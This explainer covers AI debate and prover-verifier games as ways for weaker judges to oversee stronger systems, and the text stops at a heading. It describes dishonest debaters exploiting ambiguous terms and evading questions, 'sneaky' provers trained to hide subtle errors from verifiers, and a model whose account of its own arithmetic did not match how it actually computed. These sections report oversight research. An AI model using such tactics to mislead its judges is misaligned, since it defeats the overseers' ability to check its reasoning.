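# Explaining AI decisions through adversarial explanation: can a second system make the reasoning something a human can judge?

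## What it means to explain an AI decision to someone who must judge it

Adversarial explanation is a way of checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system's decisions. One system gives an answer or proposes an action. Another explains, criticises or contests the reasoning behind it, and a person who could not have worked out the answer alone reads the exchange and decides whether to accept it. The idea belongs partly to explainable AI, the field that studies how people can understand and oversee automated decisions, and partly to AI safety, where researchers worry that systems will come to make decisions nobody can supervise.

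Explaining a program's decision used to be fairly simple. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used rules written by hand and could list the ones that had contributed to a diagnosis. A doctor who disagreed could point to the rule they thought was wrong. A trained model has no such list, because it works from a very large table of numbers instead of written rules. Its developers choose a mathematical structure with many adjustable numbers, supply examples or let the model practise, and run a procedure that gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the results.

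### Decisions without written rules

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, is a well-documented case. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and the higher score wins. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes how the company DeepMind built the program. Engineers first trained a network, the "policy", to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million examples. The policy then played over a million games against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training procedure made its choices more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. The engineers used another 30 million games of self-play to train a "value function", a network that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo used these networks to guide its search through possible continuations.

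No one ever told the program what makes a move good. Against Pachi, an older Go program, the policy won 11% of its games before self-play and 85% afterwards. Those figures are good evidence that the training worked, but they don't show why. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano writes in *Advisor games* that people trust systems of this kind because they have tested them, and beyond that may have little insight into what the systems are doing. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) observe in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers can inspect every calculation a network performs, which is a complete description of its behaviour, and still not understand it.

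This matters because good test results don't always come from good reasons. One image-recognition system from 2017 seemed to recognise horses, but it had learned to look for a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse pictures. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection would not have revealed this, but someone who knew the reason for its answers would have known where it was going to fail. There are also decisions that nobody wants to test by trying them. Christiano therefore proposes a practical definition of understanding, in which a person understands why a decision is good if they can tell it from a bad one by looking at the explanations, without carrying out both.

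### Faithful explanation, justification and check

The word "explanation" has several meanings that are easy to confuse, and an example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) helps to distinguish them. Anthropic's researchers asked its language model, Claude, to add 36 and 59. Using tools that trace part of the computation inside the model, they found paths running in parallel. One roughly estimated the total, another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one.

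An account of the parallel paths is a *faithful explanation* because it gives the factors that produced the decision. The school method is a *justification*, an argument that the decision is right, whether or not that argument produced it. Anyone who follows the method will see that the answer must be 95, but Claude did not use it. Someone who counts out 36 matches and then 59 more has done a *check* and knows the answer is right without having heard a reason for it.

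Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. A person may have no idea how to move the joints but can still judge the result on seeing it. What a person needs depends on the question they must answer. If they only need to know whether this answer is right, a check or a sound justification is enough, however the machine reached it. But how the machine reached the answer matters when they are deciding whether to rely on the system next year, or whether it treated an applicant fairly.

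People can be misled when they mistake a justification for a faithful explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It gives the example of a court that sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with the program's supposed reasons. If the court believes those are the real reasons, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Faithfulness is also hard to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness with indirect measures that rest on differing assumptions.

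Justifications are easy to produce. Zhou and Joachims, in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, took the records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, each with a score from the risk-assessment tool COMPAS. They set aside 1,235 as test cases and searched the rest for simple statements that could justify a decision, such as that people with this type of charge and this many earlier convictions reoffend significantly less often than defendants in general. More than 90% of the test cases had at least one such statement supporting COMPAS's decision, and most had usable statements for both "high risk" and "low risk". The method could even defend a system that Zhou and Joachims had built to sort defendants by race, although no statement mentioned race.

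Each statement would hold up if checked against the public records. But the search tried a huge number of combinations, some of which were bound to pass a significance test by luck, and the defendant would see only one that suited the decision. A defendant who also saw the best statement on the other side would at least learn that the data could support either verdict. A system set to argue back might provide this modest benefit.

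### How a reason can exceed its reader

Suppose someone who learned the rules of Go last week asks why AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol was good. The match commentators were not much better placed to answer. They agreed almost unanimously that no human would play it, and under the policy trained on human games, the chance of a human choosing it was 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply and later lost the game.

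A complete answer to the novice would be too long. It would have to show that the move holds up against every reply, then against everything that could follow each reply, until the end of the game. Based on around 250 choices at each of some 150 moves, Dean puts the full tree at roughly 10^360 positions, compared with an estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Each step is easy to follow, since it is only a stone placed on a board, but there are far too many steps even for AlphaGo, so it searched a small part of the tree and relied on its networks for the rest.

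A short answer might instead use *concepts the reader lacks*. Years of study would teach the novice the vocabulary of strong players, but even that might not be enough to understand move 37. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern on the board that humans had never thought of, and write that people still do not understand the concept behind the move.

Concepts of this sort are not always out of reach. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for them in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess without human games. They searched its internal states for patterns that lay behind its plans, kept those that another AI system could learn and that held information missing from human games, and turned them into chess puzzles. Four grandmasters tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions,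 and then tried new puzzles built on the same concepts. The share of their answers that matched AlphaZero's choice rose in every case:

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, and the puzzles varied in difficulty, so the exact sizes of the gains mean little. The players failed to learn one concept, which involved preferring space and active pieces to material and king safety. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle on this theme missed it in a later one. Schut and colleagues chose some of the best players in the world because such players had a good chance of understanding AlphaZero's concepts. Someone who must approve an AI decision will seldom have that level of expertise in the relevant field.

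Other reasoning rests on *patterns learned from data that no one has put into words*. AlphaGo's value function takes a board and returns a number. The number reflects the outcomes of millions of games, and there is no underlying verbal reasoning that someone could translate for the novice. A person can construct a description afterwards, but must then ask whether it is faithful or only a justification. Hewitt and colleagues concede that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, though possibly a long and cumbersome one. If so, putting a tacit pattern into words may only produce a reason that is too long.

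In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played a three-game match in Seoul against the program KataGo, with a head start of two stones. He lost the first game and said afterwards that the program's third move was completely unexpected and had wiped out all his preparation (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026). He recovered to win the match (이, *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승*, 2026). Top players train by copying the programs' moves, "even when the machine's thinking remains mysterious to them", according to *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*. A participant in the online discussion *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* compares a program's move to a mathematical answer without a proof, so a player can learn to recognise the move and still be unable to find the next one like it.

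### First system, second system and judge

The novice does have one way to judge the move. Irving and colleagues point out that another copy of the program can play the strongest reply, the original can answer it, and so on until the game is over. Then the novice counts the score. This check is imperfect because a single game between strong players is evidence about a move but not proof, and the novice still doesn't know why the move was good. The check also needs an opponent as strong as AlphaGo. If the novice played the replies, AlphaGo would win whether the move was good or poor, so the novice couldn't use the result to judge the move.

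The program that chose the move is the *first system*, the AI system whose decision or answer someone wants explained. The copy that plays against it is the *second system*, an AI system assigned to explain, criticise or contest the first system's reasoning. The novice is the *judge*, who decides what to accept after seeing the exchange. In experiments, a weaker AI model sometimes stands in for the human judge. Most decisions that matter have no final score, so the exchange has to take place in words and the judge has to weigh arguments.

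The judge is weaker than the first system by assumption, since a person who can do the task unaided can, as Christiano remarks, ignore the advice and decide directly. Where machines are no better than people, he suggests handicapping the judge to imitate the harder case, for instance by asking someone without medical training to choose between two diagnoses. Another of his examples is a computer-vision system that has to convince a blind person that its output is correct. The judge is also weaker than the second system, because a critic no more capable than the judge would tend to miss the same errors. The judge therefore cannot simply take the second system's word either.

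Christiano proposed pitting a helpful adviser against a harmful one before a judge who does not know which is which, but he found a loophole. The judge could work out which adviser had run a well-tested algorithm and trust that one. The decisions would be good, but the judge would again be relying on a track record and would understand the reasons no better than before.

Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Advocates of debate want two AI systems to argue for opposing answers, each rewarded for persuading the judge. Others would train AI systems to write reasoning that a weaker reader can check. Other proposals include critics that point out flaws without defending a rival answer, dissenting explanations, and a right for affected people to contest a decision. Some object that some reasoning will be impossible for any person to follow, and that only a machine can check it.

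They disagree on four questions. Does sound reasoning always break down into steps a person can judge? Do people judge better when they watch AI systems argue? Does training reward the truer explanation or the more persuasive one? And is the explanation the judge accepts the real reason for the decision?

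## The case for two systems that argue against each other

Advocates of debate start from a dilemma. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano imagined an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see how it turns out, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse in such cases, they permanently give up much of what these systems could do for them. Advocates hope that a second system, arguing against the first, would let people accept good designs and reject bad ones without being as good at physics as the AI.

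### Advisor games

In Christiano's *advisor game*, a friendly adviser and an adversarial one each propose a decision, and a judge may question both before choosing between the proposals. He defines a solution as an algorithm for the friendly adviser and a procedure for the judge, and it succeeds if the judge gets good results whatever the adversarial adviser does.

Advisers who disagree about a diagnosis might cite past cases or point out problems in each other's reasoning. The blind judge of a computer-vision system can't see the picture, so the explanations alone must be enough to tell the right description from the wrong one. The person who must approve the accelerator has much the same problem with the physics.

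A fair test needs an adversarial adviser whose builders had access to everything that went into the friendly adviser. Otherwise, a research team that is unusually good at building eloquent explainers could tell its judges to believe whichever adviser is more eloquent. Its friendly adviser would then beat anything other teams could build, even if eloquence had no connection with being right.

Even with a fair adversary, the judge can still trust whichever adviser ran a well-tested algorithm, a loophole Christiano calls "a glaring flaw". The judge can find out quite easily which adviser that was. If the two disagree about what the algorithm recommends, the judge has them split the computation into parts, find a part they disagree about, and split it again, until they disagree about one elementary step that the judge can check. A Merkle tree, which is a cryptographic record of the program's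 memory, prevents either adviser from changing its account along the way. Repeatedly halving a computation of a billion steps narrows it to a single step in about thirty rounds.

The blind judge could accept the label "cat" this way without learning anything about the picture. But Christiano writes that "the entire point of our procedure was to avoid trusting algorithms".

Christiano suggests that researchers could limit the records advisors keep of their training, so that an advisor cannot prove which procedure it followed and has to argue for the decision itself. They could also keep the judge from knowing which algorithms have a good record, or require a judging method simple enough to work for many algorithms and tasks. Failing that, they could inspect each solution and reject any that amounts to trusting the algorithm. Christiano found none of these repairs very satisfactory. But the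 splitting trick that undermines advisor games also gives debate most of its theoretical power.

### The debate game

Debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, does not assign either system the job of misleading the judge. The game has five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
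4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system won.
5. Each system's goal is to maximise its own chance of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

Two systems might debate whether to interview a job applicant, given the applicant's CV. The judge might be instructed that "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". Over many debates, training strengthens whatever wins, much as AlphaGo's training did with its games against itself. One model can play both sides, so each debater's answer is open to attack by an opponent as capable as the one that gave it.

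The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A "lie" here is a false statement that would help a debater win, whether or not the system intends to deceive. If the claim is true, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and training a system to win also trains it to be honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting.

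One reason to think that a debate between two systems helps the judge is that a false story has to fit everything the judge can check, while an opponent needs to find only one place where it doesn't. OpenAI built a website where people could try this. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it must decide which it is. The players can say what they like and draw rectangles on a blank copy of the picture, and each may reveal one real pixel.

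Suppose the animal is a cat, and the honest player says that the middle of a small rectangle is its green eye. The liar can't accept this, and says the picture shows a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and the honest player reveals it. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it "extremely difficult to lie" once the players knew what they were doing. They left a formal experiment for later, and sceptics can fairly object that a moral question has nothing like a pixel that a player could reveal to settle the disagreement.

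### Why one line of argument can stand for all of them

The other important idea is that the debate should end when one side has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the opening answers might have thought Bali obviously better, and one who stopped after the passport objection would have chosen Alaska.

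The complete reason for the right answer is a huge tree of points, replies and replies to replies, covering beaches, temperatures, prices and every other destination. The judge sees one path through it. That path can stand for the whole tree because the debaters chose it while trying to win. Bob could have attacked anything Alice said, so if he picked the passport answer and lost on it, there was probably no more promising attack. The novice's single game of Go was evidence about move 37 for the same reason.

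Elizabeth Barnes, who ran early experiments with debate at OpenAI, described debate to the podcast host Daniel Filan as a search. One debater has a whole tree of arguments, and the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent ends at a leaf that is sound, the judge can be confident about the rest of the tree. Barnes said the transcript isn't convincing by itself, because a judge who reads it has to assume that both sides played well and that every unchallenged claim was correct. If the opponent is weak or careless, its defeat is almost no evidence for the first debater's answer.

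The rules have to fit this purpose, so they differ from those of competitive debate, where debaters lose credit for leaving an opponent's point unanswered. Here a debater wins by refuting any one of the opponent's points, because otherwise the exchange would have to cover every branch of the argument. A debater who abandons a line of argument halfway and switches to a different answer loses. When an answer depends on many pieces of weak evidence, each debater has to state its confidence in each piece, so that the opponent can attack it only for overconfidence.

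The method in Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023) relies less on the path the debate takes. Each system defends a side, must back its factual claims with evidence, and earns more reward the more confident the judge is in its side. The judge should favour an answer strongly only after seeing a fully satisfactory case for it, and can otherwise stay at 50-50, even if one debater performed much better. A judge could in principle check such a case without an opponent, but Bowman includes one because the method would otherwise depend on human reasoning being close to infallible. An opponent will criticise the assumption that a judge is about to accept by mistake. The judge still has to be able to take in the complete case, so the method fails when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any person.

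An audience member asked Bowman why AI systems shouldn't work more like peer review, in which a researcher defends something they believe and a reviewer looks for problems. Bowman answered that people usually know a researcher's motives, but shouldn't assume that a model is defending the answer its evidence best supports. A criminal trial is a closer comparison, because everybody's motives are somewhat suspect.

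### What a limited judge could supervise in theory

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to estimate how hard a question a limited judge could settle with the help of a debate. They replace the human judge with a program, *H*, whose work can grow only moderately with the question's length, *n*, as a polynomial such as *n*² or *n*³ rather than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. They then consider what *H* could settle with different kinds of help. In the formulas below, *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

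| What the judge does | Formula | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question alone | H(q) | P |
| Checks a solution that one system found | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Hears a solution and one reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Hears a debate whose length can grow with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

A large sudoku illustrates the step from P to NP because the solution may be very hard to find, but anyone can check a completed grid. The formula for one reply means that Alice has a statement that survives anything Bob could say to it. With more turns, the pattern is that of a board game, in which a move is good if the player has a good answer to every possible reply, and so on. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns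 and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

For any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge of this limited kind for whom debate gives the right answer, provided both debaters play optimally. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) traces the mathematics to work that predates the debate proposal, by Chandra and colleagues in 1981 and by Feige and Kilian in 1997, on weak verifiers who hear arguments from opponents with unlimited computing power. No real system has unlimited computing power, and Barnes called that assumption "totally unreasonable" in the interview with Filan. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy. It gives grounds for thinking that a weak judge doesn't automatically limit what debate can settle, but it doesn't show how well real debaters will play.

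### Counting primes by halving

Counting prime numbers shows how little work the judge has to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge doesn't have to count them, because Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob points to the half with the wrong count. Alice then has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | Correct division | Bob points to |
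|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 up to 8, then 3 | 4, then 2 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 up to 12, then 2 | 1, then 1 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 up to 14, then 1 | 1, then 0 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | neither is prime | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's two numbers add up each time, and then checks a single fact, that 15 is 3 times 5. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but one of the halves would still have had a wrong count. If Alice had said 6 and divided each range correctly, Bob would have had no winning reply.

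Each extra halving doubles the range the game can cover, so a range of about 10³⁰ numbers needs only about 100 halvings. The best direct method that Irving and colleagues knew of would take around 10¹⁵ steps for a range of that size. Debate lets the judge check an answer with very little work, though the judge learns little else. Checking 15 shows that Alice's answer was wrong, but it doesn't show that the true count is 6 or explain anything about how primes are distributed.

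This works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. If he had to guess, his chance of arriving at 15 would be 1 in 16, and over 100 halvings it would be practically zero. This is why long arguments whose errors neither debater can locate, known as *obfuscated arguments*, are a serious problem for debate.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much the judge needs to read. In their example, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, the result Alice gave there, and the two values that went into it. For a computation with *s* operations, this is at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. Their main theorem extends this to every problem that a debate of moderate length can settle, showing that the amount the judge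 must read grows only with the logarithm of the input size. They again assume all-powerful debaters, and the 23 bits in the example describe logic gates, which are much easier to judge than a sentence about economics.

### When the evidence only has to be mostly right

A single error makes a count of primes wrong, but much human reasoning can tolerate some errors. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI system that has written a social-science paper and must defend one of its statistical assumptions. They suppose that people would accept the assumption if most published papers in the field were sound and supported it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers meet both conditions, and Bob doubts it.

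If Alice is wrong about the majority, the true share is at most a half, so Alice has miscounted at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those on Alice's list, as support. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim by checking one paper from the list at random, and about a 94% chance of finding at least one by checking ten. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to examine all 50. Li and colleagues' rules allow Bob to object that Alice's case is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if Bob can show this. They consider the restriction natural because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and fails if one of them is slightly off.

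With this rule, they prove that honest play is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does. An earlier protocol guaranteed this only on average over many questions, and Bob's right strategy could depend in complicated ways on Alice's. The number of repetitions the new protocol needs grows roughly as *ρ* to the power *d*, where *ρ* is a measure of sensitivity and *d* is the number of levels at which claims rest on further claims. When Alice claims two thirds, *ρ* is 4. With 99 supporting claims at each of five levels, the full tree has about 9.5 billion final claims, while *ρ* to the power *d* is 4⁵, or 1,024.

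Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it only asks human judges for verdicts. Protocols therefore still can't handle arguments that depend on many close calls, unless researchers find another way to use the judges.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

In 2018 language models couldn't yet hold a debate worth judging, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six, or four in a harder version. Neither could falsify a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading ones. The judge then picked the claimed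 digit that better fitted the pixels.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit at the start | Debate, liar need not name one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Part of this gain comes from an easier task, because the judge working alone chose among ten digits and the judge of a debate chose between two. Irving and colleagues partly offset this by letting the liar try all nine wrong digits and counting a success if any of them fooled the judge. The last column is closer to a like-for-like comparison, since there the judge of a debate chose among all ten digits and the liar won if the judge made any mistake. Accuracy still rose by 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four.

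The two debate columns differ because a liar who has to name a digit at the start can't adjust the story to whatever the honest debater reveals. Making arguers commit themselves became an important theme in later work. The successful lies tended to claim that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, perhaps because the rules didn't allow the honest debater to show a black spot where an 8 would have had ink.

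The experiment is mostly of historical interest as evidence about debate today. The debaters were an untrained search program that tried 10,000 continuations for each move and had full access to the judge. They knew more than the judge only because they could see the picture, so the experiment didn't test whether a judge can cope with debaters who reason better than it does.

### Cross-examination and shifting definitions

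AI systems couldn't yet argue in words in late 2019, so Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested debate with people instead. In the experiments described in *Writeup*, people who understood a physics problem argued for opposite answers before judges who didn't. The goal was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. Free-form argument didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent around an hour on it. The dishonest debater would pretend not to understand an awkward question, ask a different one in reply, and steer the conversation back to the most persuasive part of the false case.

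Barnes and colleagues then made the debaters focus on one disputed claim at a time, as in the prime-counting game. This revealed a subtler problem, which was that a debater could exploit a term with two meanings. One question concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that any water spills. If it means the ice together with the air, an increase in displacement would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part under attack, and the honest side had only 250 characters to explain the trick to a judge who was already confused.

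Their answer was *cross-examination*, which lets a debater at any point question a copy of the opponent saved just after the opponent made a particular statement. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't tell which meaning of the statement would now help its case. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks whichever half of the argument is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater can ask several times and show the judge two answers that contradict each other.

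The technique also closes a loophole in counting primes. In one of Barnes and colleagues' sample debates, the dishonest debater claims that there are 5 primes up to 10, including 2 "between 5 and 10". The count of 2 is right if the range includes 5, but then 5 gets counted twice, once in each half. Under questioning, the debater has to say whether "between" includes 5, and it answers that the range means above 5 and up to 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the count of 2 is wrong and the debater loses.

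Barnes told Filan that debaters were originally supposed to write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many to list. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a copy of the debater that didn't know what came later in the debate. In effect, the debater then commits itself to an enormous account that nobody has to write out, because the opponent can ask about any detail. In the theoretical model, this expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the word "cross-examination", but for the simpler move of pointing to one faulty step, which doesn't involve copies.

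Because people can't be saved and copied as software easily can, Barnes and colleagues had human debaters go back and replay the debate whenever an answer seemed to depend on what had happened in the meantime. They were hopeful about the method but suspected that a sufficiently evasive debater might still get around it. They also thought the game might have no stable best strategy. A dishonest system would do best by giving answers that its opponent can't predict but that its own copies would all agree on, which is hard when the opponent is another copy of itself.

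### What the case needs from judges, debaters and training

A judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, but must decide the final point correctly. Irving and colleagues give the example of a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debate might end with the question of whether one statement follows from three others that both sides accept, all of them about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". Someone with basic mathematical training could see that it does, even if they didn't know what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy and considered it an open question whether real people could judge so mechanically. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a habit psychologists call belief bias.

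Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that AI judges did better with debate than with a single system arguing one side, but only if the judge was above a certain level of capability. Above that level, the kind of mistake a judge makes matters more than the number of mistakes. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to cancel out during training, but expect debaters to learn to exploit a bias that all judges share.

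Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, are more concerned about judging errors of any sort. They constructed cases in which debaters make at most *d* mistakes before learning the right answers if the judge is perfect, but on the order of *d* times *k* mistakes if the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong. In ordinary machine learning from corrected examples, the extra mistakes would be closer to *k*. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how often real training resembles them.

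The debaters need to be well matched and able to find each other's errors. They also need evidence the judge can rely on, such as a pixel, a quotation or the result of running a program, because argument can't settle how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. Finally, they must be able to put their reasons into an argument. Barnes pointed out to Filan that a model may believe something only because a rule of thumb worked throughout its training. An honest debater could defend that belief only by going back through the training examples, which it won't have kept. Debate is therefore badly suited to tacit knowledge, such as AlphaGo's ability to recognize a good position.

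Training has to find the honest strategy as well. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Lechner and colleagues point out that most of the theory has shown only that a winning strategy exists, not that a system can learn it. In one of their examples, competing debaters can never learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

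In Irving and colleagues' design, a judge doesn't have to hear an argument before each decision. Once training is over, the system can simply give its answer, and whoever uses it relies on the training having worked. This dependence on training is easy to miss because the image of a judge listening to an argument suggests that someone will hear one every time. It is also uncomfortably close to the trust in algorithms that Christiano had set out to avoid.

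Buhl and colleagues would keep the debates going after the system is in use. They sketch the argument a developer would have to make before letting an AI agent do research inside an AI company. The developer would need to show that the agent had become good at the debate game, that being good at it meant being honest most of the time, that continued training would keep it honest, and that the setting could tolerate the remaining errors. The plan is therefore unsuitable for decisions where a single mistake could be disastrous. It could also fail if a model avoided certain strong counterarguments during training, so that training never reinforced them. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out and call it "a major gap". They don't think anyone can currently make a strong safety case this way.

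## The case for training systems to write reasoning that a weaker reader can check

In a debate, the systems compete in front of the judge. Other researchers want the competition to happen during training, before the person sees anything. They set a deceptive writer against a weaker model that checks its work. The person later reads a single written solution, without comments from an opponent.

The goal of this training is *legibility*, meaning how easily a reader weaker than the author can check an answer's reasoning. A legible solution justifies its answer, but it need not faithfully explain how the system reached that answer.

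### Correct answers that people can't follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran the first large test of this idea at OpenAI, using grade-school word problems. They began by rewarding a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct final answers, not for legibility. It solved more and more problems, but its solutions grew longer because it worked each problem in several ways, and eventually they became largely unintelligible.

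In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each of a model's solutions was valid. They took longer and made nearly twice as many errors on solutions the model wrote after extensive training as on those it wrote after less training. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where a reader most needs to spot mistakes.

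### The prover-verifier game

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed a game for yes-or-no questions that offers a possible remedy. A powerful *prover* sends a message to a weaker *verifier*, which then answers the question. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly. The prover is rewarded when the verifier answers yes, even if that answer is wrong.

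In one of their tasks, the verifier must decide whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. If it does, the prover learns to send the plus sign's coordinates, and the verifier learns to look there. If it doesn't, the prover sends the coordinates of whatever looks most like a plus sign, and the verifier rejects them. The verifier has learned a check that works even though the prover always argues for yes.

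A good method is *complete*, meaning some prover can always convince the verifier that the answer is yes when it is, and *sound*, meaning no prover can do so when the answer is no.

The order in which the prover and verifier choose their strategies matters a great deal. If the prover has to choose first, the verifier can exploit any information in the prover's messages, so the prover does best to send messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier sees the question before choosing, it can adopt the rule "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right, and never learn to check anything. The verifier therefore has to commit to a checking method before it knows the question, and the prover then looks for weaknesses in that method. Anil and colleagues proved that with this order, the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound methods. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies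 that neither player could improve on, given that the prover always makes its best reply.

Kirchner and colleagues extended the game to written solutions with numerical answers. One prover model plays two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky", and each round of training goes as follows:

1. The researchers collect correct and incorrect solutions and train the verifier to score the correct ones higher.
2. They give the prover new problems and assign it one of the two roles at random. In the sneaky role, its instructions are to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
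3. A program compares each final answer with the known one, and the verifier scores how convincing the solution is.
4. The helpful role earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing, and the sneaky role for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.
5. The new solutions join the verifier's training data. Both models go back to their starting state, and the next round begins.

Each new round trains the verifier on the tricks that fooled it in the previous round, so the prover has to find different ones.

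The exact reward matters too. *V* is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch. If *V* is zero or less, the prover gets −1. If *V* is positive, the prover gets *V* when the solution suits its role and −*V* when it doesn't. This rule puts being convincing first. Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, which worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to check the mathematics.

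The sneaky solutions became harder to catch. An early one, for a problem about how many glasses of lemonade were left after a sale, digressed into speculation about the seller's relatives. A later one was for a problem about two flatmates painting 1,150 square feet of rooms with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. Its only error was giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which led to the flatmates buying four gallons instead of three and paying $100 each instead of $75. Another solution from the same round was less subtle and gave the length of November as eleven days.

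### What the human readers could check

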